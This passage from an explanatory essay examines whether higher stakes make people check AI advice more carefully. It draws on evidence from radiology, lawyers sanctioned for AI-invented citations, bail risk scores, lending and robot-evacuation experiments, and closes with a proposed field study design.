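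This is strong evidence that AI support improved screening, but it doesn't show how much the radiologists checked the AI. Detection could have improved because they examined its suggestions carefully, or because the AI was accurate enough to follow with little scrutiny. If a software update made the AI worse, radiologists who had been checking it might notice, but those who had been following it would start to miss more cancers.

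Evans and colleagues' method could help tell these apart. A hospital could add past mammograms that the AI is known to have misread to the normal workflow, keep the results out of real patients' records, and measure how often radiologists correct the AI. The radiologists would believe that a patient depended on each reading, and cancer would stay about as rare as usual. If the hospital included both missed cancers and false alarms, and recorded how long radiologists looked at each image, it could also learn whether they checked more carefully when a mistake would do more harm.

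## Checking automated advice in law and finance

A lawyer can find out in a minute or two whether a case cited by a chatbot exists, whereas a radiologist often needs further tests to tell whether a faint shadow is cancer. Lawyers also sign their court filings, and a court can punish them for false ones. If people check more when more is at stake, hardly any invented cases should reach a judge.

### Invented citations in court

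Damien Charlotin, who teaches law in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that an AI made up, such as citations to cases that don't exist. The database had 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools for the decline, and doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. A separate British count reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

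Part of the recent fall may be due to a delay in finding cases. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database's total at about 712 at the end of December 2025. The latest total includes 944 cases from before 2026, so Charlotin seems to have added more than 200 older cases since then. The figures for recent quarters will probably grow too.

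Sanctions for lawyers who misuse AI vary widely. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) describes a lawyer in Maine who had to take a course on AI and set up new procedures at her firm. In Canada, a lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs, the country's highest figure according to an expert cited in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). A New York judge imposed sanctions that ended a case, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

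In Oregon, two lawyers faced $110,000 in fines and legal fees in a case the judge called a "notorious outlier", the ABA Journal reports. Their side had cited 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations in three briefs. The judge also sanctioned their client, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026).

Lawyers who file documents containing AI errors sometimes lose work instead of money. The law firm Steptoe reports that in June 2026, a Mississippi judge removed all four lawyers from a case in which both sides had filed such documents, and barred two of them from cases in her district for two years.

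### How five false citations reached a judge

Johnson v. Dunn, in which a prisoner sued Alabama's former prisons commissioner, is one of the best-documented cases. Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama described what happened in her *Sanctions Order* (2025).

In May 2025, a partner at Butler Snow, the law firm defending the commissioner, was revising two motions and asked ChatGPT for cases to support two routine points. The first was that lawyers could question the prisoner under oath while other disputes about evidence continued, and the second was that vague, general objections to a request for evidence are invalid. The partner added the citations without looking up any of them. Five were false, because the cases either didn't exist or had nothing to do with the point.

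A second lawyer, who had drafted the motions, checked the partner's changes for spelling and grammar but didn't check whether the cases were real. This lawyer didn't know that the partner had used ChatGPT and didn't normally check citations that supervisors added. The second lawyer then signed and filed both motions.

The head of the practice group, whose name was also on both motions, hadn't read the first. He approved the second within about 15 minutes, scanning mostly the facts and headings because the partner had already reviewed it.

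The prisoner's side pointed out the false citations eight days after the first filing. Manasco searched for the cases herself, could not find them, and demanded an explanation the next day.

Judge Manasco publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the bodies that license them. They also had to send her order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their other pending cases. Butler Snow paid another firm to have 28 lawyers check more than 2,400 citations in 330 earlier filings, and they found no more invented cases. She didn't sanction the commissioner, who hadn't known what his lawyers were doing.

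Butler Snow's lawyers had a lot to lose. *When AI Policies Fail* (Artigliere, 2025) reports that Alabama had paid the firm more than $40 million since 2020. The firm had warned all its lawyers about AI errors almost two years earlier, and its policy required written permission and full checks for this kind of research.

### High stakes and a low expected error rate

The cost-benefit rule can explain why the second lawyer didn't check. Suppose a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and looking up a case takes two minutes, so each check costs $10. If one in five unchecked invented cases leads to a $2,000 fine, each costs an average of $400. Checking is then worthwhile if more than 2.5% of the cited cases are invented.

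Five false citations among roughly 2,400 is about 0.2%. A lawyer who expected that error rate would expect each $10 check to prevent only about 80 cents in losses. Checking would be worthwhile only if the average loss from a false citation exceeded $5,000. Losing a major client could easily cost more than that, but it would affect the lawyer's decision to check only if the lawyer considered it a real possibility.

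The partner's behaviour is harder to explain in this way, because the partner knew that the citations came from ChatGPT and that the firm had warned about it. The partner may have expected too few errors on a question about case law after using ChatGPT without trouble for travel, diets and background research.

The partner may also have thought that a false citation would do little harm because the legal points were sound. Butler Snow later showed that real cases supported both points. Manasco called this "pure luck" and refused to reduce the sanctions because of it, since that would encourage lawyers who feel sure of their conclusion to skip checking their citations.

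Having several reviewers may have made matters worse. None of the three looked up a case. The second lawyer trusted the partner, and the practice head trusted them both, so each review made the next seem less necessary.

Manasco argued that courts needed harsher sanctions. Earlier fines had mostly run from $500 to $5,000, and she reasoned that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, there wouldn't be so many cases. Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training. But neither observation shows how many lawyers checked because of the fines.

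### Why a count of failures can't show how often lawyers check

A false citation enters Charlotin's database only if it reaches a court, someone notices it and the court writes about it. A lawyer who finds an invented case and deletes it leaves no public trace. The number of recorded cases is roughly

N × q × (1 − v) × r

N is the number of filings for which someone asked an AI for citations, and q is the share of those in which the AI invented one. v is the share of these false filings that someone checks and corrects, and r is the share of the uncorrected ones that end up in a recorded decision. Very different rates of checking can produce the same number of recorded cases, as these hypothetical figures show.

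| Filings using AI citations (N) | With an invented case (q) | Checked and corrected (v) | Recorded if missed (r) | Cases in the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 50% | 80% | 400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 90% | 40% | 400 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 95% | 80% | 400 |

A fall in the number of court filings that cite invented cases doesn't show that lawyers are checking more. Suppose better AI cuts the share of draft filings with an invented case from 2% to 1%, and lawyers respond by checking less, so that they correct 70% of these drafts instead of 80%. For every 100,000 drafts, the number that reach a court with an invented case still falls from 400 to 300.

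Auditing a random sample of filings would show how many false citations reach the court, but not how many were removed by lawyers before filing. The review of Butler Snow's 330 earlier filings has the same limit. It found no invented cases, but there may have been none to catch, since all three lawyers said they had never otherwise used a public chatbot to find citations for a court. Measuring how often lawyers check AI answers would require records of what the AI suggested and what the lawyer did next.

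### What checking costs, and who pays

Finding an invented case is the easiest part of checking legal work. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) separates errors that appear in a document, such as a false citation, from omissions, such as a missing decision that binds the court. A lawyer can look up a citation, but nothing on the page points to a missing case, so the only way to find it is to redo the research the AI was meant to save. In the rule's terms, a quick review has a d close to 1 for invented cases and close to zero for omissions.

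Software can't yet reliably detect every kind of wrong citation. Williams describes a test by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson of AI systems that look for these errors. The system that caught the most errors found 83% of them, but most of the citations it flagged were correct. The systems reliably detected invented cases, but not real cases that a brief misdescribed. If lawyers rely on such software, courts may see fewer invented cases but still see real ones misdescribed.

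Williams lists five things a lawyer can do when checking is expensive:

- turn down the task
- do it without AI
- use AI only for the parts that are easy to check
- check everything, even if that means redoing the work
- check what is practical and accept the remaining risk

The last of these can still leave the lawyer liable. Checking everything can use up the time that the AI saved.

American ethics guidance tells lawyers to adjust how much they check to the tool and the task. Williams argues that they can't do this properly because nobody has measured how often each tool fails at each task, how serious the failures are and how easily people notice them. Courts and bar associations instead prescribe training, policies and human review. One of the firms in the Mississippi case had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of its lawyers still filed invented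 citations.

Checking AI legal advice is hardest for people without a lawyer. In New York, anyone who signs a court filing takes on the same basic duties as a lawyer, and courts can sanction them too. A law firm can spread the cost of a legal database over thousands of searches, while a tenant fighting an eviction may have no database and may not know what a binding decision looks like. The tenant could lose their home, so they have more at stake than most lawyers do, but each check takes them more effort and finds fewer errors. Williams found no research on whether people who represent themselves can judge the quality of AI legal writing.

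### What lawyers and students say

All the public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) stressed that a person must verify an AI's work, and one said they would always check its citations. These statements may not predict what lawyers do in practice. The lawyers in Johnson v. Dunn might have said the same a month before they filed motions containing AI-generated citations that they had not checked.

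John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India for *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*. Students who had come across invented citations several times rated how often they checked at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for students who had never seen one. John and colleagues suggest that students start checking after a bad experience. This fits the cost-benefit rule, because seeing false citations should raise a person's estimate of the error rate. But students who check more will also find more invented cases, so the cause could run the other way.

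In the same survey, 81.6% of students knew that submitting invented cases could put a lawyer in contempt of court. John and colleagues don't report whether those students checked AI answers more than the others did. That comparison would have tested the effect of stakes more directly, although students who know the law on contempt may also be more careful in general.

An experiment could avoid these problems by giving lawyers an AI draft with deliberate errors and recording what they look up. Some lawyers would expect a partner to read the result and others a judge, and half of each group would first learn how often the AI was wrong. Including both invented and missing cases would show whether higher stakes help only with errors that are easy to find.

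### Judges and risk scores

Many American courts give judges a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial. A judge can look for facts the score leaves out, but can't look up whether the prediction is right, as a lawyer can with a citation.

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on these scores. In the first randomised trial in a real court, covering 1,891 cases, judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70% of the time. In a laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people who saw an algorithm's advice changed their prediction in only 7% of cases.

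The 70% for judges can't be compared directly with the 7% for people in a laboratory, because the 70% includes every case in which the judge would have made the same decision anyway, while the 7% counts only changes of mind. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) gives figures from the court trial that allow a fairer comparison. Among defendants who had to pay cash bail, the recommendation had also been cash bail for 149 of 238 (63%) when the judge hadn't seen it, and for 173 of 243 (71%) when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation therefore seems to have changed few decisions in court as well.

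The trial found no clear change in how often judges released people who went on to offend, or imposed conditions on people who would not have offended. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see little sign that judges rely too heavily on the scores. They also mention a study of sentencing in Virginia in which the recommendations lost influence over time.

Laboratory studies also leave out much of what a judge sees. Participants usually get a few relevant facts, such as age and criminal record, and sometimes learn after each case whether they were right. A judge also sees the defendant's manner, police reports and lawyers' arguments, some of it misleading. Unlike a judge, participants are not blamed if the defendant later hurts someone.

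### Do judges depart from the score more in serious cases?

Judges respond to how serious a case is, but not always in a way that makes them more accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Kleinberg and colleagues that compared judges' bail decisions with the predictions of an algorithm built afterwards. Judges tended to release people the algorithm rated as high-risk when the current charge was minor, and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

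A serious charge can be a reason for caution even when the risk is low, because a repeat of the same crime would do more harm. But judges in that court were legally required to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so the severity of the charge probably influenced them more than it should have. Because the judges never saw the algorithm's predictions, the study shows how they judged defendants but not when they would override advice.

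Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined judges' real overrides of an algorithm in one American city. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

The few judges who did better seem to have paid attention to useful facts that the score left out. They were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which did little to predict whether they would offend or miss court. Taking the seriousness of a case into account therefore helped some judges, but the study covered only 62 judges.

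### When a judge's own job is at stake

Elections change the stakes of a bail decision for the judge, but not for the defendant or the public. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines bail judges facing competitive elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial barely changed.

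The result is some of the best field evidence on personal stakes, because it comes from professionals making real decisions. It doesn't fit well with the idea that higher stakes lead to more careful checking, since more careful judges should have made better decisions. But it may not show greater trust in the algorithm either, because judges who became harsher would also have followed more recommendations to detain. To distinguish greater trust from harshness, one would need to know whether judges also followed more recommendations to release.

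A recommendation can also lower a judge's personal stakes in a decision. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a change in Kentucky that gave judges recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient made lenient bail decisions 30% to 40% more common. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed decisions even when the predicted risks stayed the same. The recommendations told judges nothing new about the defendant, but judges could cite them as official advice if a release went wrong.

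A simple model can account for both results. Suppose a judge treats the harm of detaining someone as a loss of 20, and the blame for releasing someone who offends as a loss of 100. The judge then releases anyone whose risk of offending is below 20 / 100, or 20%. If a lenient recommendation halves the blame to 50, the limit rises to 40%. If an election doubles it to 200, the limit falls to 10%. In both cases the judge moves closer to the recommendation without checking it or thinking it more accurate.

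Albright's result also supports the earlier guess that people with more at stake may choose whatever is easiest to defend.

### Lending, auditing and investing

In finance, the person using the advice often risks someone else's money. Suppose an algorithm recommends approving a loan, and the lender loses half the loan in 2% of such cases. Calling the borrower's employer takes 20 minutes of a loan officer's time, worth $10, and would catch half of these bad loans. The officer earns a $50 commission on each loan they approve.

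| | $10,000 loan | $100,000 loan |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss to the bank that the call prevents | $50 | $500 |
| Average commission the officer loses by calling | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Officer's effort | $10 | $10 |

The call is worth ten times as much to the bank on the larger loan, but the officer is worse off for making it in both cases. An officer paid this way has no financial reason to check large loans more carefully, unless the bank also penalises officers for bad loans.

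As with drug warnings, override rates alone wouldn't show whether officers check large loans more carefully. Large loans may need a manager's approval, and the algorithm may be less reliable on them because it was trained on fewer. It is also hard to tell whether an officer was right to refuse a loan, because nobody can observe whether the applicant would have repaid it.

Auditors have a more direct stake. If they miss a large error in a company's accounts, investors lose money, but the auditors' firm can also lose a lawsuit. A higher risk of a lawsuit raises the auditors' expected loss, even if an error would cost investors the same. Gomaa and colleagues found that auditors relied more on a decision aid when that risk was high. The auditors may have been responding to their own stakes rather than to those of investors.

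Investors who ask a chatbot what to buy bear any loss themselves. They can check some of what it tells them, such as a company's debt, in minutes, but not whether a share will rise. How the share then performs is weak evidence of whether the advice was good.

Suppose a chatbot's picks do 2 percentage points worse than the market each year on average, and the gap varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 10 points. The number of years before the shortfall would normally stand out from chance is about

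(2 × 10 / 2)² = 100

An investor could lose money for a lifetime without being able to tell bad advice from bad luck. Good luck can also hide bad advice. If each of a chatbot's tips has a 50% chance of making money, one user in eight will make money on all of the first three. Those users may then trust the chatbot with larger sums, so they have more at stake but think they have less reason to check.

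### Why the fields differ

Three things differ between these decisions besides the size of the stakes.

| Decision | Who bears most of the loss | When an error comes to light | What a check takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citing a case | The client, and the lawyer if a court notices | Often within days, or never | Minutes for an invented case, hours for a missing one |
| Setting bail | The defendant, or a victim of a new crime | Before the trial after a release, almost never after a detention | More facts about the defendant, but no certain answer |
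| Approving a loan | The lender and the borrower | Months or years after approval, almost never after a refusal | Minutes or hours for income and debts |
| Auditing accounts | Investors, and the auditor if they sue | Often years later | Hours or days of testing records |
| Buying shares | The investor | Possibly never | Minutes for a fact, impossible for a forecast |

When an answer is quick to check, the stakes should have more effect on whether people check it, but only if they expect errors. The lawyers in Johnson v. Dunn could have caught every false citation in a few minutes, and had plenty of reason to, but the one who signed the motions did not know that they contained material from an AI. Telling lawyers which passages came from an AI might therefore prevent more false citations than raising a fine from $2,000 to $5,000.

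When no check can settle the question, people with more at stake can still protect themselves from blame. A judge will almost never see proof that a person they detained was harmless, but releasing someone dangerous may lead to news coverage. Similarly, a loan officer will rarely find out that a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. Raising the personal penalty for visible errors could make both more cautious without making them better at judging risk.

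## Whether low-stakes experiments mislead about high-stakes use

Most experiments on AI advice pay people a few dollars to judge mazes, hotel reviews or photographs. Critics object to applying the results to hospitals, courts and banks for two reasons. One is that people care so little about these tasks that the experiments exaggerate how careless they are. The other is that the tasks and participants are too unlike expert work for the results to tell us anything about it. If only the first objection is right, the true rate of overreliance is lower than the experiments suggest, but if the second is right, it could be higher or lower.

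### When a more realistic task changes the result

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) showed that even a small change of task can reverse a result. Online workers looked at photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients, and it was wrong a quarter of the time. In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. This was a proxy task, a stand-in for the decision researchers care about. In the other, 102 people judged the meals themselves with the AI's help. The AI explained its answers with either photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

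In the proxy task, where people predicted the AI's answer, 62% preferred the photographs. Among people who judged the meals with both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the lists. Yet when the AI was wrong, people judging the meals got 63% right with the photographs and only 48% with the lists. The proxy task showed no such difference, so a designer who relied on it would have concluded that the choice of explanation didn't affect performance.

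Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting an AI's answer forces people to study its explanation, whereas people making their own decision can ignore it. Their two experiments show that the task matters, but they don't show whether the stakes do, because both paid participants a flat fee and neither affected what anyone ate.

Critics can also point to an experiment that other researchers repeated under more realistic conditions. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) tested whether a risk score and explanations of it helped professional fraud analysts review purchases from an online shop. Half of the purchases were fraudulent, and the analysts could only accept or decline them. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) brought back the same three analysts. This time about 15% of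 the purchases were fraudulent, as in the analysts' normal work, and they could pass doubtful purchases to a senior colleague.

In the first experiment, the score made the analysts faster but much less accurate, and the explanations restored much of the lost accuracy. In the second, the score cut the average decision time from 79 seconds to 51 and raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2%. The explanations slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions.

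Amarasinghe and colleagues also measured errors by what they would cost the shop. Because 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, someone who approved every purchase without reviewing it would be right 85% of the time, more often than the professional analysts. But the researchers estimate that missing a fraud costs the shop three times the purchase price, while blocking an honest customer costs 0.8 times the price. If all purchases were worth about the same, approving everything would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, whereas the analysts lost 8.9% with the score.

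Here the simpler experiment made AI advice look more harmful than it did under realistic conditions. But the researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear which mattered. They tested only three people, who saw the conditions in a fixed order and may have got faster with practice. The purchases were old ones, so no money depended on the decisions.

### Bonuses and professionals

Defenders of low-stakes experiments reply that if low pay caused overreliance, bonuses should remove it. In the paid experiments compared earlier, bonuses sometimes reduced overreliance, but much of it remained. In Nairobi, a bonus worth more than a month's income barely improved people's reasoning. Critics can answer that even a large bonus is unlike the prospect of harming a patient or losing a professional licence.

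Defenders of low-stakes experiments also point out that professionals make similar mistakes. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on the same tutoring decisions. When the AI's label was wrong and came without an explanation, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and online workers 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on these questions, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the mistakes. Experience helped, but a study of online workers alone would still have given a roughly accurate estimate for tutors.

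*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* tested whether physicians notice when a diagnostic AI gets worse. Only 6 of the 48 participants reported noticing without a prompt, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. Their average trust in the system still fell from 3.40 to 3.03, so some may have reacted to the errors without realising that the system had changed.

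These results answer the objection about expertise better than the one about stakes, because the professionals were also taking part in experiments. Fewer studies compare experiments with real work, and their results conflict. *The "laboratory" effect* found that radiologists read mammograms better in the clinic than in the laboratory, but Evans and colleagues found that they missed more cancers in the clinic.

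### Following a robot out of a fire

One group of researchers tested people's trust in robots in an emergency, both on a screen and in a building. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had online workers find their way out of a virtual maze. Before starting, each person chose whether to follow a guide robot, which either went straight to the exit, took a long way round or stopped in a corner with no exit. Everyone then chose again before a second maze.

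In one experiment, people could earn a $1 bonus for each maze, but the bonus began to shrink after 30 seconds and disappeared after 90. In the other, people earned a flat $2 and had to imagine an emergency that they would survive only if they got out within 60 seconds.

| | $1 bonus | Imagined emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the robot for the first maze | 85% | 70% |
| Chose it again after it guided them well | 83% | 97% |
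| Chose it again after it guided them badly | 70% | About 50% |

People were quicker to abandon a bad robot in the imagined emergency, as the cost-benefit view predicts if they took the danger seriously. But the two experiments used different participants and robots that looked different, so the imagined emergency may not explain the whole difference.

The result was very different in a real building. In the experiment reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), 26 people met a guide robot during an ordinary task, then encountered artificial smoke and a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot, including 13 who had seen it guide people badly a few minutes before. If each of those 13 had only a 50% chance of following it, as in the virtual emergency, the chance of all 13 doing so would be about 1 in 8,000.

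In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a robot led participants, who didn't know what the study was about, to a conference room. When they opened the door and found smoke, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building rather than the marked doorway they had come in through. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had entered.

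The virtual emergency therefore seems to have understated how readily people follow a bad robot, the opposite of what critics usually expect. But the stakes may not be the reason. Robinette and colleagues suspect that people under time pressure saw the robot as an authority. The robot had also made its earlier mistake while leading people to a meeting, not out of a fire, and the exit it pointed to in the main experiment may have been a good one. The researchers say they can't tell which version is closer to a real emergency.

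### What else differs between experiments and practice

Even an experiment with realistic stakes could misestimate overreliance, because experiments differ from practice in other ways. The table shows whether each difference probably makes the estimate too high or too low.

| | Typical experiment | Professional use | Experiment's figure for overreliance is probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | 25% to 50% | Usually much lower | Too low |
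| Expertise | Online workers or students | Trained staff | Slightly too high |
| Time pressure | One task, for less than an hour | Several tasks, over a whole shift | Too low |
| Feedback | None, or after every answer | Late or never | Too low if feedback exposes frequent errors, too high if it shows that errors are rare |
| Habit | A new system | Months of use | Too low |
| Means to check | Often none | Records, tests and colleagues | Too high |

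The evidence is clearest for error rates. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people monitored automation less well when it was reliable and noticed more failures when it failed more often. Even with unreliable automation, they caught fewer problems than people doing the job by hand. *Transparent systems, opaque results* adds that people depend more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than they should. People may therefore miss a large share of a very accurate AI's errors and still reject too many of its right answers.

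The evidence on time pressure and habit is mixed. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending. But online workers may also rush, because many earn more by finishing sooner, and sentencing recommendations in Virginia lost influence as judges got used to them.

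The effect of feedback depends on how often the AI is wrong. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people learned from feedback after each question that the chatbot was often wrong. If an AI is almost always right, people learn from the same feedback to expect no errors. Constant feedback in an experiment can therefore make people look either more or less careful than they would be at work.

Giving people a way to check can greatly reduce overreliance, as highlighted routes did in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched pictures for a letter T among Ls while an aid drew boxes around possible Ts. They could see whether a box contained a T, and the aid improved their performance on pictures with a T even when only half its boxes were correct.

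However, people don't always use the checks they have, and an AI can change how often they ask for a second opinion. The fraud analysts passed 5.9% of purchases to a senior colleague without the risk score, but only 2.2% with it. This wasn't necessarily careless, since they caught about the same share of frauds either way (48.6% and 49.3%).

Nobody has measured all these effects in one setting, so they can't be added up to correct an experiment's figure. Three of them suggest that overreliance is higher in practice than in experiments. For an expert with time and good sources, the other effects could outweigh these three.

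### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions, can help explain why people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, as in the mammogram study by Evans and colleagues. It separately measures how well a person can tell right answers from wrong ones and how suspicious an answer must look before the person rejects it.

Suppose wrong answers look more suspicious than right ones by D standard deviations on average, but the two overlap. Let p be the share of answers that are wrong, M the loss from accepting a wrong answer and F the loss from rejecting a right one. Measured from the average right answer, the threshold that minimises losses is

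threshold = D/2 + ln[((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)] / D

The table shows what happens if D is 2 and the person considers both mistakes equally bad.

| AI error rate | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% | 79 |
| 10% | 54% | 1.8% | 54 |
| 2% | 83% | 0.2% | 17 |

The person is equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones in every row. Overreliance rises from 16% to 83% only because most answers that look suspicious are now right.

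Higher stakes can offset this, but only if they increase the loss from accepting a wrong answer by a larger factor than the loss from rejecting a right one. At a 2% error rate, accepting a wrong answer must be 49 times as bad as rejecting a right one for the person to go back to missing only 16% of errors. If both losses grow tenfold, the person's threshold for accepting an answer stays the same.

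Experiments on visual search support the idea of a shifting threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people looked for common or rare targets. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (standardised effect 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other things didn't clearly change (0.13). The reluctance was greater when the difference in frequency between common and rare targets was larger, and when people got feedback after every picture. Expertise and time limits made no reliable difference.

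The true effect may be smaller than 1.80. Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because the others lacked the necessary data. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects. People checking a legal argument may behave differently from people searching a picture.

The limited evidence on rewards suggests that stakes help people find rare targets but don't fully make up for the rarity. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rarity affected people's searches more than reward did. But people found rare targets faster and more accurately when targets had unequal rewards than when the rewards were equal.

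Other remedies have had modest success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that adding test images with known targets worked no better than having two people screen each image.

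Rare errors matter more as AI models improve. In the example, cutting the AI's error rate from 10% to 2% removes four-fifths of its mistakes, but the number that get past the person falls by only about two-thirds, from 54 to 17 per 1,000. The person becomes a less useful safeguard, even though the overall result is better. Experiments in which the AI is wrong half the time also become a worse guide to practice, because users seldom face those conditions.

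### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would take place during real work, with planted errors that can't harm anyone. It would vary the stakes for each person and record whether they check. Evans and colleagues did part of this by adding old mammograms to radiologists' regular work under invented names and record numbers, and blocking the results from becoming official reports. All 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, and the hospital's ethics board had approved the study. The researchers added the mammograms so slowly that the share of cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%.

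An insurer could do something similar with staff who use an AI to decide how much to pay on claims. Researchers would add invented claims to the normal queue, some with a wrong AI recommendation and some with a right one. They would randomly set each invented claim at, say, $400 or $40,000 and keep everything else the same, including the visible signs of an error. The software would block payment on the invented claims. All claims would have to follow the same approval process, or staff might check the larger ones less because they expect a manager to check them.

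The software would record whether staff opened the original invoice, how long they spent on it, whether they phoned anyone and what they decided. Researchers shouldn't ask staff to explain their thinking as they work. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud while judging meals, 8 preferred the photographs, like the people in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking made participants think harder about the explanations.

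The planted errors could also make staff more careful. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines whether inserted test cases reduce misses. The insurer should therefore keep planted errors rare and reveal them only at the end of the study.

That makes the study large. Suppose staff catch 60% of the errors in small claims and 70% in large ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of wrong answers needed at each level of stakes is about

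n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 353

If the AI is wrong half the time, it takes about 700 answers at each level of stakes to include 353 wrong ones. If it is wrong 2% of the time, it takes 17,650 at each level, or 35,300 in total. Fifty people who each handle 40 claims a day would need about 18 working days to handle that many.

These figures apply when every answer comes from a different person. If each person instead judges ten wrong answers at only one level of stakes, and two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, to about 990 wrong answers per level. If each person sees both levels, differences between careful and careless people largely cancel out. The number needed then falls to about 0.8 × 353, or 282, provided that everyone responds to the stakes in roughly the same way.

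Researchers need far fewer answers to measure how often people check than to measure how often they catch errors, because people can check an answer whether or not it is wrong. Telling a 60% checking rate from a 70% rate takes about 353 answers at each level of stakes, however often the AI is wrong. Researchers would still need the larger sample to learn whether the extra checks caught any errors.

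The three views predict different results. If staff check large claims more and catch more errors in them, that would fit the cost-benefit view. If they check more but don't catch more errors, that would suggest that extra effort doesn't improve detection. If they don't check more but the number of recommendations they accept changes, that would point to a shift in trust.

To test whether low-stakes experiments mislead, the same staff would then work through similar claims that they know are invented, with the same AI error rate and access to invoices. Any difference in checking would come mainly from knowing that no real money was involved.

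### How to read an existing study

Before applying a published figure to a hospital, court or bank, readers need to know what it is a percentage of. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), AI advice misled question-answering teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had initially been right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people adopted 61% of an AI's wrong suggestions. These figures can't be compared directly as measures of carelessness, because only the first excludes cases where people were wrong to begin with.

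The second figure also comes from questions on which the AI had low confidence and showed its two best guesses. People who rejected its wrong suggestion were still right only 28.9% of the time. A bank that used this figure to predict mistakes on routine loan applications would probably be too pessimistic. The bank would also be wrong to assume that rejecting bad advice leads to a good decision.

How often the AI was wrong and where its errors came from also matter. The review by Blanchard and colleagues includes studies in which researchers planted incorrect suggestions and others, such as one by Bean and colleagues on medical questions from the public, in which they used a chatbot's own mistakes. Planted errors can be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. A study in which the AI is wrong half the time reveals little about how a pharmacist will react to the first bad recommendation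 in a month.

What participants can look up matters as much as their profession. A study of doctors who couldn't open the patient's notes is a poor guide to how doctors behave on a ward where they can. A judge setting bail has no way to look up the right answer, so an experiment without outside sources may be more relevant to bail decisions. It also matters whether the researchers recorded checking or only final decisions.

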